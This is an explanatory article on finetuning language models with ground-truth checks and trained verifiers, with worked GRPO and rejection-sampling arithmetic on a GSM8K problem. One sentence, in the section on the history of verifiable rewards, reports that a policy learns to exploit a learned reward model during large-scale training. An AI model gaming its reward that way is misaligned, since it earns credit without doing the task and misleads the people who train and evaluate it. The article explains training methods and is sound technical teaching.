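# Access to verification in language model finetuning: ground-truth rewards and trained verifiers

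## How is a language model finetuned, and how can its answers be checked?

Finetuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to make the model answer questions, write programs or solve mathematics problems. Some finetuning methods only train the model to imitate solutions supplied by people or other models. A method has access to verification if it can also use feedback on whether the model's own attempts are correct. Researchers are still studying how much this feedback helps and when imitation works just as well.

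*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to find how many each person eats. The dataset pairs this problem with a written solution (4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 / 16 = 6) and a final answer, 6, called the reference answer. A training method can use the written solution or only the reference answer, and the two choices lead to quite different algorithms.

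### Tokens, policies and traces

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and any text generated so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "96 / 16 =", a decent model might give "6" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over all other tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

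Reinforcement learning has a name for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions: a policy. Here the actions are tokens and the policy is the language model itself, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. One complete attempt at a problem, from the first generated token to the last, is a trace. If the model in training produced it, the usual word is rollout. The probability of a whole trace $y$ for a problem $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

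$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Writing out the steps before the final answer can make a model much more accurate. Cobbe and colleagues finetuned a six-billion-parameter model to write out its solutions, and it solved 20.6% of test problems. When they finetuned the same model to give the final number directly, it solved 5.2%.

Pretraining sets a model's initial parameters $\theta$ by adjusting them over a very large body of text so that the tokens that come next become more probable. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pretraining minimises the average of $-\log p_\theta(s)$ over the training texts $s$. A model that has had only this training continues text, which is different from answering questions. In an example from Lambert (2025), a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,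 the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B is given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies the name, then goes on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. The finetuned Tülu 3 405B answers in two sentences and stops.

Lambert divides training after pretraining into three methods: supervised finetuning, preference finetuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference finetuning mostly concerns style and human taste. The cookie problem has a right answer, so the other two methods are the relevant ones.

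### Learning from the written solution

Supervised finetuning (SFT) raises the probability of the written solution, token by token. Call that solution $y^*$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Suppose the model has reached "8 × 12 =" and gives the correct next token, "96", a probability of 0.5. That position adds $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. If a training step raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution drops to about 0.11. Every token of the solution adds a term like this, so even one short solution gives the optimiser dozens of terms to reduce.

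SFT runs tend to go smoothly. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports one on a few hundred worked solutions. Over 313 steps, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307, and the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the worked solution. At test time, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes, and Verma warns that the loss can fall even when the model writes garbage on its own.

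The SFT loss does not measure whether a solution is correct. If the written solution had said that 96 / 16 = 8, the same procedure would have raised the probability of the 8. It also gives no credit for a correct solution that uses another method (each batch of 24 gives each person 1.5 cookies, and four batches make 6), because the loss depends only on the tokens in the written solution.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

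Reinforcement learning puts the written solution aside. The policy generates its own trace $y$, something assigns that trace a reward $r(x, y)$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

If the reward is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one, $J$ is the policy's probability of solving a problem, averaged over the training set. Most recipes subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and a frozen earlier copy. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from that copy.

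There is an obvious difficulty. The reward comes out of an ordinary program, and nobody can differentiate "is this string equal to 6?" with respect to the model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods get around this by differentiating the probability of the trace instead:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

This formula follows from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that we can estimate by sampling. The number $b$ is a baseline, a guess at how much reward to expect on this problem. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all traces sum to 1 and so the gradient of that sum is zero. It reduces the noise in the estimate by weighting each trace according to how its reward compares with $b$.

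Policy-gradient training raises or lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is a sum over tokens and so is the same quantity that appears in the SFT loss. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, writes both methods as one formula in which two things vary, the source of the traces and the coefficient on each token. In SFT, the traces come from a dataset and every coefficient is 1. In reinforcement learning, the traces come from the policy and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be negative. Training can then directly lower the probability of a wrong trace that the model produced, which SFT never does.

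### From an attempt to a 0 or a 1

For the cookie problem, the reward can come from a ground-truth check, which is a fixed program that compares the attempt with the reference answer without using a learned model. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the usual design of such a check as a program that extracts a substring, normalises it and compares it with the reference. The alternative is a trained verifier, a model that has learned to predict whether an attempt is correct.

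Extraction has to find the answer in a page of free text, so prompts commonly tell the model where to put it. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) adds this instruction to each problem: "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}." The box is a LaTeX command that a program can search for. Verma's extractor returns an answer only if the text contains exactly one box. A looser rule takes the last number in the text, but it fails when a trace ends by repeating a number from the question.

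Normalisation then removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as spaces, a trailing full stop, or different LaTeX spellings of the same fraction. The checker in *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a language model for code, goes further. It builds a set of equivalent expressions for the model's answer and another for the reference answer, using string replacement, numerical evaluation and the symbolic algebra package SymPy, and accepts the answer if the two sets overlap. A second, independent checker also runs, and the answer passes if either checker accepts it.

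The comparison itself can be by string or by value. By string, 0.5 and 1/2 differ; by value they match. Finally the program returns 1 or 0. Here is what a strict extractor followed by a comparison by value would do with five attempts at the cookie problem:

| How the attempt ends | Extracted | Value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `each person eats \boxed{6}` | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| `\boxed{6.0}.` | 6.0 | 6 | 1 |
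| `\boxed{96/16}` | 96/16 | 6 | 1 |
| `8/16, so \boxed{0.5}` | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| `so the answer is 6` | nothing | none | 0 |

The last attempt is correct but scores 0. This is a false negative, one of the two ways a check can be wrong. The check also ignores the reasoning, so a trace with two errors that cancel out would still end with 6 in the box and receive the full reward.

The policy receives the problem and writes a trace without access to the reference answer, 6. The checker has that answer and passes only its verdict to the training algorithm.

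The details of the reward vary between systems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags, regardless of whether the answer is right.

### Programs and proofs

Matching against a stored answer doesn't work for code, because any number of different programs can correctly solve the same task. Instead, the checker runs the program. Suppose the task is to write a function that takes the number of batches, the dozens per batch and the number of people, and returns the cookies per person. A unit test is an input with its expected output. For example, 4, 2 and 16 should give 6, and 1, 1 and 12 should give 1. A simple reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this approach for competition programming, where the system evaluates each response against a set of predefined test cases. The tests serve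 the same purpose as the reference answer for the word problem, and someone has to write them.

In formal mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean checks the answers. Lean is a programming language in which proofs are written as programs, and a small trusted core checks every step. The model is given a formal statement, say that 4 × 2 × 12 / 16 = 6, and has to write a proof that Lean accepts. Nobody needs to have proved the statement beforehand. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), the model generates a whole proof and is rewarded according to whether it compiles in Lean, with a separate reward for format. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines the reward for the whole proof with Lean's feedback on each tactic, meaning each command in the proof, so the training signal can distinguish a tactic that worked from one with a type error.

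Some puzzles can be checked without a stored answer. A filled Sudoku grid may be hard to produce, but a few lines of code can confirm that it obeys the rules. He, Weir and colleagues (2026) argue in *RESYN* that requiring reference answers limits training to problems whose answers are already known, and they instead store each problem with a program that checks answers. They had a language model write the problem generators and checkers, and after filtering they kept 418 environments, each pairing a generator with a checker.

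### One update with numbers

The policy-gradient formula left the baseline $b$ open. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper option, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy attempts the same problem several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. Each attempt $i$ then gets an advantage:

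$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the $G$ attempts in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.

Say the policy makes eight attempts at the cookie problem. Two of them reach 6. The other six get as far as "8 dozen", forget to convert dozens into cookies, divide 8 by 16 and answer 0.5. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the mean is 0.25. For 0/1 rewards with $k$ correct out of $G$, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the standard deviation as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{12}/8 \approx 0.433$. So:

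- each correct attempt has advantage (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- each wrong attempt has advantage (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

GRPO gives every token in a trace that trace's advantage. The update raises the log-probability of each token in the two correct traces with weight 1.73 and lowers it for each token in the six wrong traces with weight 0.58. The total advantage of the correct traces equals that of the wrong traces in magnitude, up to rounding (2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58).

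Because of that balance, the pushes cancel on the opening that all eight attempts share, "4 × 2 = 8 dozen". The token "8", for example, gets two pushes up and six pushes down, which cancel exactly if every trace carries equal weight. The original GRPO formula divides each trace's contribution by its length, which leaves a remainder when lengths differ. The main remaining effect is at the step where the two groups differ, where two traces went on to multiply by 12 and six went on to divide by 16.

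By Bay and Yearick's theorem, the update equals the standard deviation times the gap between the average correct gradient and the average wrong gradient, $0.433\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$, where $s$ is the gradient of a trace's log-probability. Consider a toy model with one adjustable number, which controls the fork and gives the correct branch, multiplying by 12, a probability of 0.25. The gap is then exactly 1, so the update is 0.433. With a step size of 1, chosen to make the change visible, this adds 0.433 to the correct branch's log-odds and raises its probability from 0.25 to about 0.34. The next eight attempts would contain nearly three correct ones on average.

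A real update has two restraints on top of this. In *DeepSeekMath*, token $t$ of attempt $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \tilde\rho_{i,t}A_i\big) - \beta\,\text{KL}_{i,t}$$

to the objective, which averages these terms over the tokens of each trace and then over the $G$ traces in the group. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the trace, and $\tilde\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the band from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The clip removes the incentive to move a token much further once that ratio has left the permitted band. Verma puts the usual band at about 20% either way. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a far looser setting of $\varepsilon = 10$ for its first reinforcement learning stage, on the grounds that a low value cut off the gradient for many tokens. On the first step after sampling the ratio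 is 1, the clip does nothing, and the arithmetic above holds as it stands, leaving aside length weighting and the KL term.

The advantages depend on how the group splits:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Std. deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
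| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, all eight attempts have the same reward, so each reward equals the mean and the numerator of the advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The reward therefore contributes nothing to the update, even though the policy generated eight full traces. SFT on the problem's written solution would still have produced a gradient.

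Such groups are common. A policy that solves a problem with probability $p$ gets a unanimous group of $G$ attempts with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight attempts, that is about 10% at $p = 0.25$ and about 66% at $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the measured solve rates of the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. A GRPO variant called DAPO discards these groups and samples other problems until the batch is full. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the cookie example +0.75 and −0.25.

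On problems of the right difficulty, the small changes add up quickly. Verma trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, with eight attempts per problem. Accuracy on the separate test problems rose from 81.7% to 94.6% within 100 steps, then stayed roughly flat. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, GRPO raises the probability of success, defined as giving an answer the check accepts, above the starting model's.

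### Where the practice came from, and where the answer key runs out

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for everything after pretraining. *Tulu 3* keeps the existing objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the learned reward model with a verification function. Training used PPO, a reward of 10 for a correct answer, and about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics and half instructions whose constraints a program can check. GSM8K accuracy rose modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6%, for the model with eight billion parameters and stayed at 93.5% for the one with 70 billion. *Tulu 3* gave the method its name and a place in a general-purpose pipeline, but it notes that earlier work had already trained models on answer matching for mathematics.

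*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, credits *DeepSeek-R1* with making the approach popular. *DeepSeek-R1* applied GRPO to a pretrained model without any SFT, using 16 attempts per question and only rule-based rewards. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, had used scores from a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* used fixed rules for reasoning tasks because, in its team's experience, a policy learns to exploit a learned reward model during large-scale training.

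These checks all require an answer, tests or a formal statement stored with each training problem. A user's new question usually comes with none of these. If a user asks the finetuned model how to divide a different number of cookies among a different number of people, there is no stored answer to compare with the boxed number. Programs and proofs are a partial exception, because the user can supply tests or a Lean statement with the question. For an ordinary word problem, the user can accept a single trace, or sample several and have a verifier score them, because a verifier that has already been trained can do this without an answer key.

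## What does it mean for a finetuning algorithm to have access to verification?

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) defines access to verification by distinguishing algorithms that copy worked solutions from those that check the policy's own attempts.

Write $\pi_b$ for the base model, meaning the model about to be finetuned, and $\pi_e$ for an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model. A verifier-free algorithm receives $n$ traces from the expert and no rewards:

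$$\{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^n, \qquad y_i \sim \pi_e(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

A verifier-based algorithm receives $n$ traces from the base model, each with a reward label, and never sees the expert:

$$\{(x_i, y_i, r_i)\}_{i=1}^n, \qquad y_i \sim \pi_b(\cdot \mid x_i), \quad r_i = r(x_i, y_i)$$

Suppose $n = 8$ and every $x_i$ is the cookie problem. The verifier-free algorithm gets eight competent solutions, while the verifier-based algorithm gets eight of the base model's own attempts, two scored 1 and six scored 0. Its only evidence that dozens must be converted to cookies is that the two attempts that multiplied by 12 scored 1. Setlur and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this second kind of data becomes more valuable than the first as the token budget grows.

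The verifier in a verifier-based algorithm can be a string comparison with the reference answer. The definition doesn't require a separate model that judges solutions, though the name suggests one. A verifier-free algorithm may well learn from traces that are all correct, but it gets no feedback on its own attempts.

The definition also depends on the signal the algorithm queries, rather than on what the dataset contains. The expert's solution to the cookie problem, for example, ends in 6. An algorithm that sampled attempts from the policy and compared their answers with that 6 would be querying a reward, so it would no longer count as verifier-free, even though its dataset had not changed.

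Many real methods mix these pure cases. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives the policy the opening of a worked solution and lets it write the rest. The method trains the policy on the opening with the SFT loss and on the continuation with a reward.

### Who scores, on which problems, how often and when

Two methods can both be verifier-based and still have very different amounts of verification available. "Access" runs together at least four questions.

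The score for a model's output can come from a fixed check, a trained model or a person. In its last reinforcement learning stage, *DeepSeek-R1* added trained reward models for general queries to its fixed rules for reasoning tasks. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as preferable. Its scores measure preference rather than correctness, so an algorithm can have plenty of reward without access to verification. People can also mark solutions, and *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) mentions verifiers trained on human judgements of every step.

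Access to verification also depends on which problems the score covers. An answer key covers only the training problems. Setlur and colleagues distinguish this case from one where the algorithm uses the labels to fit a verifier and then queries that verifier on test problems. *V-STaR*, an example of the second case, uses answer keys and unit tests to label attempts at the training problems and trains a verifier on those labels. At test time, the verifier ranks the policy's candidate solutions to problems whose answers were not in its training data.

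The number of scores matters too. The reinforcement learning run in *DeepSeek-R1* that started without SFT scored 512 attempts per step (32 questions, 16 attempts each) over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million labels. It made 1.6 passes over its questions, so it had roughly 208,000 questions. With an answer key, someone has to supply 208,000 answers once, and every further label takes only computation. If people marked the attempts instead, at one minute each, this would take about 44 years of full-time work. A verifier-free algorithm's budget is a number of expert traces rather than scores, so $n$ can stand for very different amounts of money in the two halves of the definition.

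Access also depends on whether the algorithm can spread its label budget over several rounds. Setlur and colleagues' definition allows one batch of labels on the base model's attempts. The *DeepSeek-R1* run had more access than this. It sampled 8,192 new attempts from the current policy about 650 times, so later labels covered mistakes that the improved policy was still making.

An algorithm can use scores to update the policy during training, to select among the policy's attempts at inference, or both. Selecting among attempts does not require changing the policy.

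### Sorting the common methods

| Method | Who or what scores the model's attempts | Where the scores act | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | nobody | nowhere | verifier-free | The model learns from other people's solutions and gets no feedback on its own |
| Distillation from a stronger reasoning model | nobody | nowhere | verifier-free | The expert is a model instead of a person, but the student still gets only traces |
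| Rejection sampling followed by SFT | usually a fixed check | training problems, as a filter | disputed | Labels select the traces, and the update then imitates them |
| Reinforcement learning on 0/1 labels | a fixed check | training problems | verifier-based | The label decides how each of the policy's own attempts changes it |
| Reinforcement learning against a trained verifier | a trained model | training problems, including ones with no stored answer | verifier-based | The scores have the same role, though they are now predictions |
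| Best-of-N | usually a trained verifier | new problems, at inference | verifier-based | The scores decide which attempt the user sees |

Majority voting, like best-of-N, samples many attempts, but it does not use verification. It returns the most common final answer without scoring any attempt.

Distillation, the training of a smaller "student" model on a stronger model's output, can be verifier-free by the definition even when verification shaped the training data. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek produced a family of smaller models by finetuning existing ones on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, without running reinforcement learning on the students. Lambert describes how DeepSeek made such a dataset, also of roughly 800,000 samples. It sampled from a model near the end of large-scale reinforcement learning and filtered the results by rejection sampling,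 and about three quarters of the final mix were reasoning problems. Correctness checks had therefore shaped both the teacher and the choice of traces before the student was trained.

Setlur and colleagues also treat s1, a model finetuned on about 1,000 selected reasoning traces from another model, as verifier-free, because their definition covers only the finetuning algorithm and not how its data was produced. This is a reasonable convention for comparing algorithms. However, successful distillation shows what the student needed, but not whether anyone could have produced the traces without verification.

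### Rejection sampling: labels first, then imitation

Rejection sampling is harder to place, because the checking and the imitation belong to the same method. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave an early and influential version. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats a short loop:

1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples, so that it writes out reasoning and an answer for each training problem.
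2. Keep the attempts whose final answer matches the reference answer.
3. Finetune the original pretrained model on those attempts with the ordinary SFT loss.
4. Use the new model to generate the next set of attempts, and stop when accuracy levels off.

With GPT-J, a model of six billion parameters, STaR reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A model 30 times larger, finetuned to give answers directly, reached 73.0%. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies a later variant called RAFT (reward-ranked finetuning). Unlike STaR, RAFT samples several attempts per problem instead of one, and continues training from the current model instead of going back to the pretrained one.

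On the cookie problem, such a method would keep the two attempts that ended in 6, raise the probability of their tokens, and discard the other six attempts.

Setlur and colleagues treat rejection sampling followed by SFT as verifier-free. This is clearly right for the SFT step alone, which receives good traces but no rewards and would run the same way if a person had written the traces. The "expert" that SFT imitates here is the base model restricted to its successes.

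If the definition is applied to the whole loop instead, it matches the verifier-based case almost word for word, because the traces come from the base model, a check labels every one of them, and no outside expert is involved. The disagreement is about what counts as part of "the algorithm", and the choice affects how many labels get counted. Counting only the surviving traces gives $n = 1{,}000$ whether the base model solves a problem 25% of the time or 1% of the time, but producing those traces takes about 4,000 labels in the first case and about 100,000 in the second.

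### Is imitating the survivors already reinforcement learning?

Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient. The policy gradient weights the gradient of each attempt's log-probability by $r - b$. If the baseline $b$ is zero, a correct attempt has weight 1 and a wrong one has weight 0, so the policy gradient equals the SFT gradient on the correct attempts, up to a scale factor. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes the same point about RAFT, and Xiong and colleagues call RAFT "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for this kind of training.

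For a single small step on fresh attempts, discarding the wrong attempts doesn't change the expected gradient, because the choice of baseline doesn't affect it, but it does add noise. In the toy model with one adjustable number, where the correct branch has a probability of 0.25, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. With $b = 0$, which discards the wrong attempts, an attempt contributes 0.75 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.1875. With $b = 0.25$, a correct attempt contributes 0.5625 and a wrong one 0.0625, and the average is again 0.1875. But using the wrong attempts in this way reduces the variance from about 0.105 to 0.047.

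The bigger loss comes when training takes many steps on the same batch, as SFT normally does. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, work out what SFT is optimising in that case. Suppose a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generated the attempts. The expected reward of the new policy can be rewritten as an average over the old policy's attempts, each reweighted by how much more likely it has become:

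$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, r(y)\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, it holds that $u \geq 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio, with rewards of 0 or 1, gives

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; c \; \mathbb{E}_{y \in D^+}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{const}$$

where $D^+$ is the set of successful attempts and $c$ is the old policy's success rate. The right-hand side is the SFT objective on the filtered data. SFT therefore pushes up a lower bound on the expected reward. The inequality is exact only at $u = 1$, when the policy has not yet moved, and the bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

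Qin and Springenberg illustrate the drawback with a two-lever game. The right lever always pays 1, and the left one pays 1 half the time. A collector pulls each equally often and keeps only the pulls that paid, so the filtered data contain twice as many right pulls as left ones. SFT reproduces that ratio, so the resulting policy pulls right two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, while always pulling right would earn 1. Detecting the problem requires the discarded failures, because the filtered data would show the same 2:1 ratio if both levers always paid and the collector preferred the right one.

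Collecting fresh labels fixes much of this. If the new policy collects its own data and someone filters it again, the odds in favour of the right lever double each round, and the average reward rises from 0.833 to 0.9 to 0.944. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same limitation for language models. Training without negative examples encourages the policy to stay close to whatever generated the data, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples. The paper also gives a reason to accept that limit, since training on old negative examples can make a model fail catastrophically.

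### Two different meanings of "reward"

The reward in Qin and Springenberg's derivation is whatever the filter selected for, so it doesn't follow that all SFT has access to verification. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) restate the bound with a reward of 1 for reproducing the expert's solution and 0 for anything else. Jiang and colleagues write ordinary SFT as reinforcement learning with a similar matching reward, divided by the probability of the solution under the current policy. Like the SFT loss, both rewards measure agreement with the dataset, whether or not its solutions are correct.

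Qin and Springenberg finetuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning traces that earlier researchers had selected for quality and diversity. Reweighting the examples to tighten the bound raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 56.7% to 66.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. Nobody scored the finetuned model's attempts during training, so the method counts as verifier-free, even though it is derived from reinforcement learning.

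The claim that SFT is reinforcement learning is about the objective, whereas access to verification is about the information the algorithm receives. It seems fairest to say that the whole rejection sampling loop has access to verification during training, on training problems, and uses the labels only as a filter.

This matters for reading experiments. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several methods, using 1,024 problems per iteration and four attempts at each for both RAFT and GRPO. The two methods thus bought the same 4,096 labels per iteration. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was:

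| Method | Attempts it learns from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 23.6% |
| RAFT | correct only | 52.3% |
| RAFT++ (adds probability ratios and clipping) | correct only | 56.1% |
| GRPO | correct and wrong | 56.3% |

Every trace that RAFT learned from had passed a check, and the policy produced new attempts in each iteration. The comparison is therefore much better evidence about the value of wrong attempts when labels are already available than about the value of verification. Classifying RAFT as "verifier-free" would make the same result look like evidence that verification adds very little.

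### What each method throws away

Even that value is inconsistent. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations and then slowed down. They attribute the slowdown to a lack of variety in its attempts, because the entropy of its policy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over different continuations, had fallen quickly. Wrong attempts could also do harm. On a smaller Llama model, a plain policy-gradient method with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline did worse than RAFT (24.2% against 25.9%). Dropping the problems on which every attempt had failed, which GRPO does automatically, produced the largest improvement.

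A filter also discards the solve rate. With eight attempts per problem, an easy problem that the policy always solves adds eight traces to the training set, and a hard one that it solves once adds only one. In GRPO, the easy problem contributes nothing, while the single success on the hard one gets an advantage of +2.65.

Filtering also discards information about how many tokens each attempt used. Suppose one surviving attempt takes 30 tokens and another reaches the answer 6 after 900 tokens of detours. The filter keeps both, and since the SFT loss has a term for every token, the longer attempt contributes 30 times as many terms. A 0/1 reward doesn't record length either, but a token limit can make the reward depend on it. Xiong and colleagues stopped attempts at 4,096 tokens, and an attempt that has not reached its answer by then will normally count as wrong. Reinforcement learning can lower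 the probability of such an attempt, whereas a filter only leaves it out of the training data.

Imitating an expert avoids some of these losses and has others. A worked solution is available even for problems that the policy never solves, but the learner finds out nothing about which mistakes it tends to make. STaR runs into the opposite difficulty. Its loop gets no signal from a problem on which the model fails, so progress stops once the model solves no new ones. Zelikman and colleagues' remedy was to show the model the reference answer as a hint, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and keep the result if it ended in that answer. They then removed the hint from the training example. (Some later methods keep the reference answer and drop the checker altogether.)

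Wrong attempts can also be used for training. Hosseini and colleagues finetuned the policy on correct attempts, as STaR does, and trained a verifier on both correct and wrong ones. At test time, the verifier picked among candidate solutions. This raised test accuracy on mathematics and programming problems by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier self-improvement and verification methods.

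## How is a verifier trained, and what can it do that an answer key cannot?

A trained verifier can score attempts at problems that no answer key covers, but its own training labels usually come from an answer key. The recipe goes back to Cobbe and colleagues, who published it in 2021 together with GSM8K and the cookie problem:

1. Finetune a model on the written solutions for two passes over the training set, so that it produces plausible attempts.
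2. Sample 100 attempts at each of the roughly 7,500 training problems.
3. Label an attempt 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
4. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict the label from the problem and the attempt.

This gives about 750,000 labelled attempts without anyone marking them by hand. The finetuning in the first step stops early because the model's attempts soon become less varied, and a verifier needs to be trained on many different attempts.

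Call the verifier's output $v_\phi(x, y)$, a number between 0 and 1, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give the usual loss, binary cross-entropy. With $r$ for the 0/1 label, it is

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)}\big[\, r \log v_\phi(x,y) + (1-r)\log\big(1 - v_\phi(x,y)\big) \big]$$

A score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss if the attempt is correct and about 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive. If the verifier cannot tell eight attempts apart and two of them are correct, the loss is lowest when it gives all eight a score of 0.25. This is why we can read the score as a probability. (Cobbe and colleagues actually used squared error, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.)

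The reference answer appears in the loss only through $r$. The verifier never receives that answer as an input, so it can run on a new problem just as it did in training.

### What Cobbe and colleagues found

At test time, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 attempts at each problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. With the full training set, a six-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a finetuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. They describe this gain in accuracy as roughly equivalent to making the model 30 times larger. The comparison doesn't account for compute at test time. If compute per token is proportional to model size, generating 100 attempts with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much compute as generating one with the large model, before any scoring.

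The verifier didn't help when the training set was small. OpenAI, where Cobbe and colleagues did the work, suggests in its summary that the verifier then memorises the final answers. On the cookie problem, a verifier can reduce its loss by learning either that attempts ending in 6 are correct or that dozens must be converted before dividing. Only the second lesson is useful on a new problem, and it becomes the easier one to learn only when there are many training problems.

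Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to predict the final label after every token of the attempt. It learned more slowly than a verifier that made a single prediction at the end, but it overfitted less and ended up more accurate. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

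### Carrying labels over to problems without answers

The main use of a trained verifier is to judge solutions to problems whose answers are unknown, after it has learned from labeled solutions to problems whose answers are known. Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier only on GSM8K's school-level problems, then used it to choose among 32 attempts at much harder problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The share of problems solved rose from 28% to 44.6%.

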